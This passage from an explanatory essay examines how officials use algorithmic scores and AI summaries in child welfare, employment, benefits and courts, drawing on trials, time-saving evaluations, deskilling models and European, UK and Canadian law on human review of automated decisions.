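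The workers achieved this by choosing better among families with the same score. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than children not investigated by teams without the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, up from 6 per cent. The workers didn't investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring families more often than before, so anyone who had measured only how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the teams ignored it.

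With the score available, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills infer that the score saved workers from piecing together a long history and let them concentrate on whether something had changed. A family with many old reports might be in no new danger, and one with few might have just taken in a violent relative. Word counts are crude evidence of what people were thinking, but the pattern of results fits this explanation. Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in the notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

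Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule did no better than teams that had the score, although the difference was too small to be sure of. Under the rule, the agency would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children without clearly protecting them better.

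The score also seemed to reduce one racial gap. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it the rates were similar. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The trial's results are close to what the economic model of prediction and judgement implies. The score augmented the workers' judgement instead of automating their decisions.

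### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, staff at Polish job centres interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and software sorted the person into one of three profiles. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. Questions that sounded open had a fixed list of answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22, according to HIIG, a German research institute. HIIG reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

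The profile determined what help a person could apply for. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that the profile shut many people out of employment programmes, with no right of appeal. The clerk's power to change the profile was therefore one of the few protections they had.

Clerks changed just under 1% of profiles, according to early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most didn't have time to consider the decisions in detail, and they also feared repercussions from supervisors if a change was later questioned. The labour ministry had called the system advisory, but it also wanted job centres to make more consistent decisions, which clerks would have undermined if they had often used their discretion to change profiles.

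The published figure may miss some of the clerks' discretion. A clerk who thought a profile would be wrong could have chosen a different answer from the 22 available during the interview, which would not have counted as an override. The hospital doctors Lipsky described did something similar when they put outpatients on the pre-admission list. The ministry could have looked for answers that clerks changed just before submitting the form to find out how common this was.

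Employment services may leave officials unusually little room for judgement. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 studies and found that automation reduced officials' discretion most in this field, where the work was already highly standardised. But only four of the studies concerned employment services, and only one courts.

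### Why some officials depart from the score

| | Facts the tool lacked | Time | Cost of departing from the tool | How often officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Address, details of the charge, officer's warnings | Hearings under five minutes | No approval needed, but possible blame | 18% of recommendations |
| Allegheny call workers | The call, and correct records when the tool failed | Enough to look up records | Supervisor's approval | 34% of flagged cases |
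| Colorado teams | The new report | A quarter of discussions took 15 minutes or more | None | No recommendation to depart from |
| Polish clerks | Anything outside the fixed answers | Too little to consider most cases | Fear of repercussions | Just under 1% of profiles |

Officials can improve on a score only if they know something relevant that it leaves out. Most of the bail judges had such information but used it badly. The kind of information probably matters. A report that a child has a fresh bruise bears directly on whether the child is in danger, whereas an out-of-state address is of little use to a judge. Grimon and Mills also think it helped that the Colorado workers knew exactly what the score omitted. The workers could treat the score as a summary of the past and add what they knew about the present.

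How hard it is to justify an override seems to matter too. Allegheny's staff overrode a third of the flags despite needing approval, so requiring approval doesn't stop people who have good evidence and a supervisor willing to listen. Polish clerks seem to have had neither the time to collect evidence nor much confidence that a supervisor would support them. Public blame can also discourage overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution did little for public safety.

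The four settings differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each factor contributed. An agency could find out by changing one factor at a time. For example, it could give a random half of its clerks ten extra minutes per case, or let a random half change a profile without giving a reason, and then compare the number and quality of profile changes between the two halves.

### What a low override rate means

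A low override rate like Poland's is not enough to show whether officials properly check the computer's profiles. Critics often treat it as proof that officials rubber-stamp them, while defenders can reply that clerks had little to correct because the profiles were usually right. Two job centres that each profile 1,000 people would both have an override rate of 1 per cent if clerks in the first corrected all 10 of the tool's errors and clerks in the second corrected only 10 out of 200.

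To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how often officials override wrong advice and how often they override right advice. In Allegheny County, the fault in the tool made it possible to measure this. Staff overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken flags, compared with 34 per cent of all flags. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still investigated most of the families that the tool had flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, since most of the scoring errors were small.

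Other offices can test whether officials agree with the tool without waiting for a fault. They can ask a random sample of officials to record their own decision before they see the tool's. If officials would have chosen a different profile for only 1 per cent of people, the low override rate reflects agreement. If they would have chosen differently for 30 per cent but changed only 1 per cent, they are accepting the tool's choice in most cases where their own differs. To find out which choices were right, the office would also have to follow what happened to the people for whom the two differed.

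In Poland, deference is the more likely explanation, because clerks lacked time and feared their supervisors. The profiles may have been good advice, but that would be hard to show, because a profile was supposed to measure a person's potential for employment and also decided how much help they got. Someone in the third profile who stayed unemployed might have had poor prospects from the start, or might have found work with the training that the profile denied them. To distinguish these explanations, the ministry would have had to give some people in the third profile, ideally chosen at random, the help reserved for the second, and count how many found jobs.

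## Where the saved time goes and what happens to skill

Polish clerks rarely had time to question a profile, while the Colorado teams made most of their gains on cases they discussed at length. If time to think matters this much, a tool that speeds up casework could improve decisions just by giving officials more of it. Ministers told MPs in a statement that AI tools were "liberating civil servants" (UK Parliament, 2025). Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* put the time saved in one trial at 1,130 working years annually, which people could spend on "higher-value tasks".

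### Minutes, output and thinking time

Minutes saved on a task, decisions per official and time spent weighing each decision are separate quantities. Suppose a caseworker has 360 minutes a day for cases. Each case takes her 60 minutes to read, 20 to weigh and 10 to write up, so she decides four a day. A summary tool then cuts the reading to 30 minutes. How long she can spend weighing each case depends on how many she is expected to decide each day.

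| | Cases a day | Minutes to weigh each case |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 4 | 20 |
| With the tool, same target | 4 | 50 |
| With the tool, higher target | 5 | 32 |
| With the tool, higher target | 6 | 20 |
| With the tool, higher target | 7 | 11 |

If T is the time available, n the number of cases, r the reading time and a the writing time, the time left to weigh each case is

w = T/n − r − a

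If the target is six cases a day, the extra cases take up all the time saved. If it is seven, she has little more than half the thinking time she had before the tool. An evaluation that measured only reading time would show the same 30 minutes saved per file at every target.

A higher target can still be a good use of the saved time, because people waiting for a benefit gain from a quicker answer. At five cases a day, claimants get faster decisions and the caseworker also has more time to think. But whoever sets the target decides how to divide the saved time between speed and care, and people can easily overlook that choice if they focus on the minutes saved.

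Small time savings disappear especially easily. Saving 26 minutes in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day frees about 6 per cent of it. An official who decides 16 cases a week would use up almost exactly that much time by deciding one more.

### Two official accounts of the Copilot trial

The figure of 26 minutes saved a day comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). From October to December 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 UK public bodies could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in their email, documents and meetings. In a survey towards the end of the trial, respondents picked a range for the time they saved each day. The evaluators averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the top one, "more than an hour", as 60 minutes. About 17 per cent of respondents noticed no clear saving.

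The survey had no comparison group, and only 7,115 people replied. They were probably keener on Copilot than the rest, since only 2 per cent of them had never used it, whereas about a fifth of all licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. Microsoft still applies their average to all 20,000 licence holders. On the most pessimistic assumption, that those who didn't reply saved no time, the true average would be about 9 minutes.

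Over 70 per cent of users agreed that Copilot cut the time they spent on searching and mundane tasks and gave them more time for strategic work, but nobody measured how they spent the time they saved.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, also ran its own evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The pilot had 1,000 licences, and 300 users kept diaries for a week, recording how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the user didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. This adjustment cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. Drafting a document still saved 1.3 hours.

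The correction is sensible for unwanted pictures, but it undervalues brainstorming. If an adviser spends 20 minutes asking for objections to a proposal, and would never otherwise have looked for any, the diaries show those 20 minutes as lost, even though the adviser has gained some of the extra thinking that ministers promise.

The two evaluations found roughly similar time savings. Multiplying the department's corrected averages by the number of times people recorded each task gives about 25 minutes saved per diary-keeper per working day. The evaluations differ on what those savings led to. The department's evaluators found no robust evidence of higher productivity, and the six colleagues without Copilot whom they interviewed hadn't noticed any improvement. But measuring productivity wasn't a key aim, and with so few of these interviews, the evaluators could easily have missed a modest gain.

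The department also watched people work, in 11 sessions with and without Copilot. Users summarised reports more accurately than non-users, and in under 13 minutes compared with almost 42. They finished slides more than seven minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while non-users scored 5. In Excel they were both slower and less accurate. With so few people, one strong or weak performer could have produced any of these gaps.

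### A randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff chose either a document task or a data task and first did a short exercise unaided. The researchers then randomly gave some of them an AI tool built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and compared their work with that of the others. Graders didn't know who had used the tool.

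| | Documents (76 staff) | Data (67 staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the tool | 1.89 out of 4 | 36.5 out of 40 |
| Average score with the tool | 2.21 out of 4 | 32.3 out of 40 |
| Average time without the tool | 50 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 33 minutes | 33.5 minutes |

With the tool, quality on documents was 17 per cent higher and the work took 34 per cent less time, but quality on data was 12 per cent lower and the difference in time could easily be due to chance.

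In the document task, people answered questions about an insurer's long annual report. The tool searched the report for relevant passages and wrote an answer from them. This helped when the information was all in one section, but people with the tool did worse on questions that required combining facts from throughout the report. Spotting the decisive conflict in the disability claim, between a corridor test and a note on page 87, also requires combining facts from separate places.

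In the data task, people without the tool had a spreadsheet with tables already set up. Many were data specialists who had chosen the task because of their expertise, so they had little room to improve. The tool turned typed questions into database queries, and small slips in wording led to wrong answers. For example, some participants asking about an insurer's capital ratio left out the word "ratio" and got a different figure. Current models are much better at data work, so the fall in quality is weak evidence of how a new tool would perform. Exact wording is likely to matter for longer, since a tool can't always detect that a user meant to ask something else.

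The estimated gain of 17 per cent is probably somewhat too high. Two of the document questions could be answered with a yes or no, and a quarter to a third of the people without the tool wrote little more than that, which earned them at most 1 point out of 4. The tool usually wrote a fuller answer. The gain fell to about 12 per cent once the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds and first scores. Participants also timed themselves, and about a quarter of those who signed up dropped out.

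Even so, the trial is better evidence than the Copilot surveys that a tool can save officials time without lowering the quality of their reading. But it ended when people handed in their answers, so it can't show how they would have used the 17 minutes they saved.

### What people do with the time

The best evidence on where the saved time goes comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including office clerks, lawyers and teachers, and linked their answers to official pay records. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent said they put the time they saved into other tasks at work. In an earlier version of the study, fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks or leisure, according to Fortune (2025). Chatbots had no measurable effect on hours or earnings, and the researchers could rule out average changes of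 more than 2 per cent.

"Other tasks" could mean spending longer on a difficult file or opening the next one. AI had created some of these tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output.

Officials give similarly mixed answers. Some of those interviewed at the Department for Business and Trade used the time for strategic work, while others attended training or went for a walk at lunchtime. Front-line staff may have less choice. Heloise Dunlop, a researcher at the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that departments with many front-line jobs report the smallest savings, because a work coach in a job centre still has back-to-back appointments.

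A tool can also improve an official's attention even if it saves no time. Probation officers in England and Wales use Justice Transcribe to take notes of their meetings. It saved over 25,000 hours across more than 150,000 meetings, or about 10 minutes each. Officers who no longer have to write during a meeting can also watch and listen to the person they're supervising, which may matter more than the time saved.

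No published study appears to have tracked what officials did with the time AI saved them. The Home Office measured 23 minutes saved per asylum transcript, but not whether caseworkers spent any of that time on the decision. An agency could find out by giving every unit the tool, raising the caseload target in a random half of the units, and logging how long caseworkers keep a file open after they finish reading the summary. It could then compare the decisions with a careful reading of the whole file to see whether the extra time improved them. If prediction and judgement are complements, the units whose target was not raised should gain more from the tool.

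### The augmentation trap

Officials also learn to judge files by reading them. A caseworker who has read several hundred knows which kinds of evidence tend to conflict and where in a file the awkward details usually turn up. This helps her guess what a summary might be missing, which is much harder for a colleague who has read only summaries.

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model this cost. Let S be a worker's skill, measured by what she produces unaided, and u the share of her work that she does with AI. Her output is

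(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

Here α is what the tool contributes whoever uses it, and β is how much more it contributes in skilled hands. The γ term makes the gains shrink as use grows, because people delegate the easiest tasks first. Skill changes according to

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

where S̄ is her full potential and κ is the speed at which people learn and forget. Someone who does half her work with AI eventually falls to half her potential.

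Suppose S̄, α, β and γ all equal 1, κ is 0.3 a year, and the manager choosing u discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. The best choice is then to do an eighth of the work with AI. Output immediately rises from 1.00 to 1.11, then declines with skill, falling below 1.00 after about seven years and settling at 0.98. A manager who foresaw this would still adopt the tool, because the early gains outweigh the small, distant loss. Warning managers about lost skill therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

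Workers who choose how much to use the tool never end up worse off over their careers than they would have been without it. They can end up worse off if a manager who plans less far ahead chooses for them, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap. In their illustration, a manager who expects to stay three years has staff do 26 per cent of their work with AI, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 per cent. The manager's choice leaves the worker with about three-quarters of her potential skill, instead of the 86 per cent she would have had under her own.

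A production target can have the same effect as an order to use the tool. In the caseload example, the caseworker can finish only four cases a day unaided, so a target of six forces her to use summaries on nearly every file.

The model predicts worse outcomes for junior staff. If the tool largely replaces skill (β below 1), juniors gain most from it, so they use it most, learn least and come to need it more. Experienced colleagues gain little, use it sparingly and keep improving. In one example, anyone who starts with less than a third of their potential skill eventually loses all of it, while anyone who starts with more reaches their full potential.

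A more reliable tool can make the problem harder. *Managing the Human Fallback* models workers who learn by staying involved and by taking over when AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) concludes that they need to be more involved to keep their skill as failures become rarer. If e is the rate at which skill erodes, l the rate of learning and π the chance that the tool fails, the share of involvement that keeps skill constant works out as

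e/(e + lπ)

If officials gain and lose skill at equal rates, the figure is 67 per cent when the tool fails half the time and 91 per cent when it fails one time in ten. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that officials will read fewer files as a tool improves, so the two effects oppose each other.

Managers may not notice the loss of skill. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the trap to whole organisations and points out that managers see the savings on wages, but no account shows the later cost of having too few experienced people.

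These models use illustrative numbers that nobody has estimated from an office's records. Caosun and Aral assume that using AI always reduces skill on balance, though they acknowledge that people might learn from a tool or develop new skills, such as evaluating its output. It is also unlikely that anyone's skill would fall to zero. The models are more useful for identifying who is at risk, namely junior staff whose managers are under pressure to raise output this year.

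### Evidence that skill declines

Caosun and Aral cite several recent studies. Ehsan and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists for a year and found that AI support first made them more productive but gradually dulled their judgement, an effect they call "intuition rust". In a study by Barcaui (2025), students who learned with ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days than those who learned without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that people who delegated coding tasks to AI learned least. Those who used AI but stayed mentally engaged learned more, although still less than people who worked without it.

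Only the cancer study concerns experts losing a skill they already had, while the other two concern people who failed to acquire one, which is the more relevant worry for a new caseworker. None of the three tested officials, and it is unclear whether reading benefit files resembles reading scans or learning to code.

Senior Australian officials already see junior staff losing opportunities to learn. Hart, Dickinson and colleagues interviewed 37 of these officials, from 22 government bodies, for *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025). Experienced staff were increasingly using AI to take minutes and write first drafts of briefings, which used to be junior work. Juniors learn from these tasks by hearing how senior people argue about a policy and finding out what was wrong with their drafts. One interviewee warned of "learned helplessness" among staff who lack the analytical skills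 to use AI well. Another described people deferring to the tool because "maybe it knows something that I don't".

An official also pointed out that removing the drudgery could make jobs more psychologically demanding. A caseworker who used to alternate between difficult claims and routine filing might face difficult claims all day and be too tired to use the extra time well.

The researchers interviewed only senior people about their views, between late 2024 and early 2025. Junior staff might have said that nobody learns much from taking minutes. Hart and colleagues still have good reason to want new training routes, because the old one depended on chores that nobody will miss for their own sake. Dunlop said in July 2026 that the UK civil service still had no workforce plan to decide which skills it should keep.

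### How tools can help new staff

AI often helps beginners most. At the Central Bank of Ireland, people who scored in the lower half on the first document exercise improved from 1.38 to 2.12 with the tool. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time. A fairer comparison is with weaker readers who didn't have the tool. If the halves were of equal size, the published averages imply that those readers scored about 1.73, so the tool added roughly 0.39 points to the weaker half's scores. It added 0.23 to the stronger half's. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the difference between these gains could be due to chance, though it fits what researchers have found in customer support and professional writing.

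If a summary helps a new caseworker notice what an experienced one would have found unaided, claimants benefit because the outcome depends less on who handles their case. A Brookings essay accepts that AI narrows the gap between new and experienced workers in routine work, but argues that the economy will come to rely on a small group of experts whose successors nobody is training.

The Irish trial measured how well people did with the tool, but not whether they learned from it. The researchers had tested everyone unaided at the start. Repeating that test after six months of use would show whether the weaker readers had caught up or did better only while using the tool. Either result is plausible. A newcomer might learn to recognise conflicting evidence faster from a tool that puts the corridor test beside the physiotherapist's note, with page numbers, than from a year of reading alone, but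 a tool that supplies only a finished summary gives her little to learn from.

Caosun and Aral recommend that people regularly work without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand, and that juniors write their own analysis before they see the AI's. In the invented benefit office, new caseworkers who read one file in six without the summary would decide about 5.5 cases a day instead of six, still well above the four they managed before the tool. If the office raised the target to seven, caseworkers would have no time for this practice, because they would already be short of time to think.

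## Human review: what the law requires and what works

A caseworker who decides six claims a day from summaries still signs every decision. Her signature matters legally because European privacy rules give people extra protection against decisions that no human really made.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises with suitable safeguards. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, the EU's highest court reads this right as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

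Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, an agency cannot avoid the prohibition just by having an official click "approve". Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. In the hypothetical disability claim, the caseworker had the authority but never saw page 87, so on a strict reading the refusal was solely automated.

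The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When OQ asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had taken the decision. As Michalsons explains, the court rejected this argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

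Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies two arguments behind the ruling. The first was the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. The second was that people would be left with a gap in protection, because they can demand meaningful information about the logic of a decision only if Article 22 applies. If the score didn't count as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to provide that information, and the lender couldn't, because it had never seen the calculation. The judges then sent the case back to Germany to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

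This comes close to treating a decision as automated whenever an automated system determines the outcome, even if a person signs it. A benefit office that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off score would have trouble arguing that its caseworkers make the decisions, though a statute might still authorise the practice.

This reasoning is harder to apply to a summary than to a score. Anyone with the records can count how often a low score led to refusal, but a summary contains no number to compare with the outcome. A claimant would have to show that a different summary of the same file would have led to a different decision, and only the office could run that test.

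### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Until 5 February 2026, UK law banned organisations from leaving significant decisions to software, with some exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. As the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, organisations can now leave most significant decisions to software, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention.

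A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The legal publisher Chambers notes that Article 22A also makes profiling relevant to that question. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A risk score clearly does this. A summary may only shorten what others wrote, so an office that relies heavily on summaries could still have a better legal argument than one that relies on risk scores.

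Lawyers and regulators describe "meaningful" somewhat differently. Chambers' advice to employers calls for a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The caseworker in the disability claim meets that test without opening the file. The ICO's older guidance on AI was stricter and expected reviewers to consider all available input data. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft update from March, covers how organisations can tell whether the new rules apply to them. The ICO's draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Ministers may also define the term in secondary legislation, which Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for.

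The reform may reduce token review. Under a ban, an agency that lets software take its decisions may be breaking the law, so it has a reason to add an official's signature even if the official hasn't properly reviewed the decision. Under the new rules, it can admit to automation and provide the safeguards. But the change makes little difference to the disability claim, because Article 22B keeps tight limits on solely automated decisions that use health data. The benefit office would still have good reason to insist that its caseworkers decide.

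### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government avoids much of this argument because its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making defines an automated decision system as technology that "either assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. A tool is therefore still covered when an official signs off the decision. The government's guide to the directive's scope includes systems that present relevant information to a decision-maker, a description that fits case summaries well.

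Under Canada's directive, which covers only federal bodies, departments must assess a system's likely impact on a scale from I to IV and publish the result. At the two upper levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also give notice that they use the system and explain the decisions it contributed to. In Canada, the invented claimant would therefore be more likely to learn that a summary existed, though she would not necessarily receive it.

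Such a broad definition has a drawback, because even harmless tools need paperwork. But the scale of impact allows lighter duties for less important tools, whereas a rule based on "solely" applies either fully or not at all.

### The preparatory-task exemption

The EU's AI Act instead lists "high-risk" uses, including assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, helping to examine asylum applications, and helping judges to research facts and law. Whether a tool is on the list depends on what its supplier intends it for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that human involvement doesn't affect this, so a supplier can't take a tool off the list simply by requiring an official to approve its output.

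Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk tools to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a tool must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

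Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for an assessment. The European Commission wants this exemption read narrowly and gives examples.

| Task in the draft guidelines | Could the exemption apply? |
|---|---|
| Turning visa documents into text and filing them in fixed folders | Yes, if the tool hides and ranks nothing |
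| Labelling material "useful" or "less useful" for the official | No |
| Pointing a benefits official to relevant law and internal guidance | Yes |
| Recommending an outcome or evaluating the case | No |
| Checking past eligibility decisions for unusual patterns | Yes, if it proposes nothing on live cases |

BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?* interprets the draft as exempting tools that summarise documents. That interpretation is reasonable for a tool that shortens a regulation, but less convincing for one that summarises a case. Leaving a page out of a case summary has much the same effect as labelling it "less useful", and such labels count as value judgements under the draft. Under the draft, a preparatory tool should also supply only general input and not materially influence the outcome. Lee and colleagues found that almost a third of models' decisions changed when the models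 were given plain summaries instead of company filings.

Two other parts of the draft would make most of the invented benefit office's software high-risk. A tool that profiles people can never use the exemption, so the risk score could not be exempt. The draft also treats modules that together influence individual decisions as one system, so the search tool, summary, score and drafted letter would all count as high-risk, even if the search tool alone would not. Whether a stand-alone summary would count is arguable. The supplier, which has an interest in the outcome, makes the first assessment, and supervisory authorities can challenge it later.

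None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk tools now start on 2 December 2027, and proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation. The European Commission adds that older tools intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly first. It also says its guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

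A supplier can fall under several of these regimes at once. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of a language-model tool for police, whose supplier is subject to the high-risk duties, the GDPR and any national rules on police data.

### Guidance for judges

Judges also read long files under time pressure, and Canadian courts have set limits on how they may use AI. In March 2026, *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that didn't exist. Quebec's courts responded with joint guidelines that describe judging as a fundamentally human responsibility, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, reports that judges may use AI to rephrase or translate their own text and to find information within specified sources, but not to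 analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons. A tool that finds every mention of "walk" in a file would be acceptable, but a summary of the medical evidence probably would not, because summarising involves deciding which evidence to include.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, is more encouraging. Its first *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) opened with a rule against delegating judicial decisions. Eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer that the council's principles shape how their judges use generative AI. The second edition, from October 2026, encourages judges to use AI within limits and lists appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*).

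The council doesn't normally expect individual judges to disclose their use of AI, just as it doesn't expect them to disclose a law clerk's help. Courts as institutions should disclose which tools they use, how they tested them and what safeguards apply. The parties could therefore find out that the court has a summarising tool, but not whether their own judge relied on it. The comparison with clerks doesn't account for scale, because a shared tool could omit the same kind of fact in every courtroom that uses it.

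### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person with enough authority will correct a faulty tool. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they restrict solely automated decisions, stress officials' freedom to override, or require human input to be meaningful. He argued that people mostly can't do what such policies require, because they follow bad advice, override good advice and don't notice how a tool changes their priorities.

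Green thinks these rules can also do harm. A promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a tool that nobody would accept on its own, and when the tool fails, the agency and supplier can blame the official who signed. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using the tool at all, provide evidence that their planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

Later experiments with professionals support him. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose invented patients. Their accuracy was 73 per cent unaided and fell by 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Pictures showing which part of the X-ray had influenced the model made no significant difference.

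The best reply to Green is that oversight can work if officials have information the tool lacks and time to use it. Allegheny County's call workers caught some of the scores that a technical fault had corrupted, and their decisions differed less between Black and white families than decisions based on the tool alone would have. The Colorado teams protected children better with a score than without one. Green's evidence shows that oversight often fails, but not that removing the official would be better.

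People in the process may also be useful even if they seldom improve accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, such as justifying a decision to the person affected or treating that person with dignity. An official might fill these roles well while catching few errors. The agency should then say that these roles are the official's purpose, and find another way to catch errors.

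Green could accept most of this reply, because he wants agencies to produce the kind of evidence that the Colorado trial supplied. But where nobody has run a trial, Green would make the agency wait, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight without obliging anyone to measure how many planted errors officials catch. His position seems stronger for decisions such as asylum, where a mistake can be irreversible. But requiring public approval for every summarising tool would be excessive, and the public reviewers might be no better than the officials at spotting faults.

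### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking officials to commit to a view before they see the AI's suggestion is the best-tested remedy. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people recruited online chose a substitute ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They followed wrong suggestions less often when they had to think first, for instance by choosing before they saw the AI's answer, than when they simply received a suggestion with an explanation. However, they liked the designs that made them think first the least.

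*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) reports a less encouraging test with experts, in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the tool less often whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Recording an answer first took no extra time, but it made the radiologists less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool.

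Asking caseworkers to form their own view before seeing the AI summary would take extra time in a benefit office. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray anyway, but a caseworker would have to read the full 140-page file and would lose the half hour that the summary saves. Doing this for a random tenth of files would add about three minutes per case on average. It would directly protect only those files from the summary's influence, but the office could also use them to estimate how often the summary changes decisions across all cases.

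### Links to the source

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. They relied more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on its wrong answers when it gave sources.

Links probably work by making it easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with AI advice. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided, but made little difference when the maze was easy. A link to page 12 in a 140-page file should therefore help more than a link in a two-page letter.

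If a summary makes 20 claims and each takes half a minute to check, checking them all takes ten minutes, a third of the time the summary saves. Caseworkers could instead spend about two minutes checking the three or four claims that decide the case. Neither experiment involved officials. Links also can't lead caseworkers to facts that the summary omits, so an office would need to combine them with a prompt for conflicting evidence.

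### Reasons for agreeing

Many offices ask officials for a reason only when they reject the tool's recommendation. This makes agreeing easier. Polish clerks, for example, worried about having to defend changing a profile the tool had assigned. Asking for a reason whether officials agree or disagree would make the burden equal. No published experiment with officials appears to have tested this, so the case for it rests on what happens in offices where only disagreement requires a reason.

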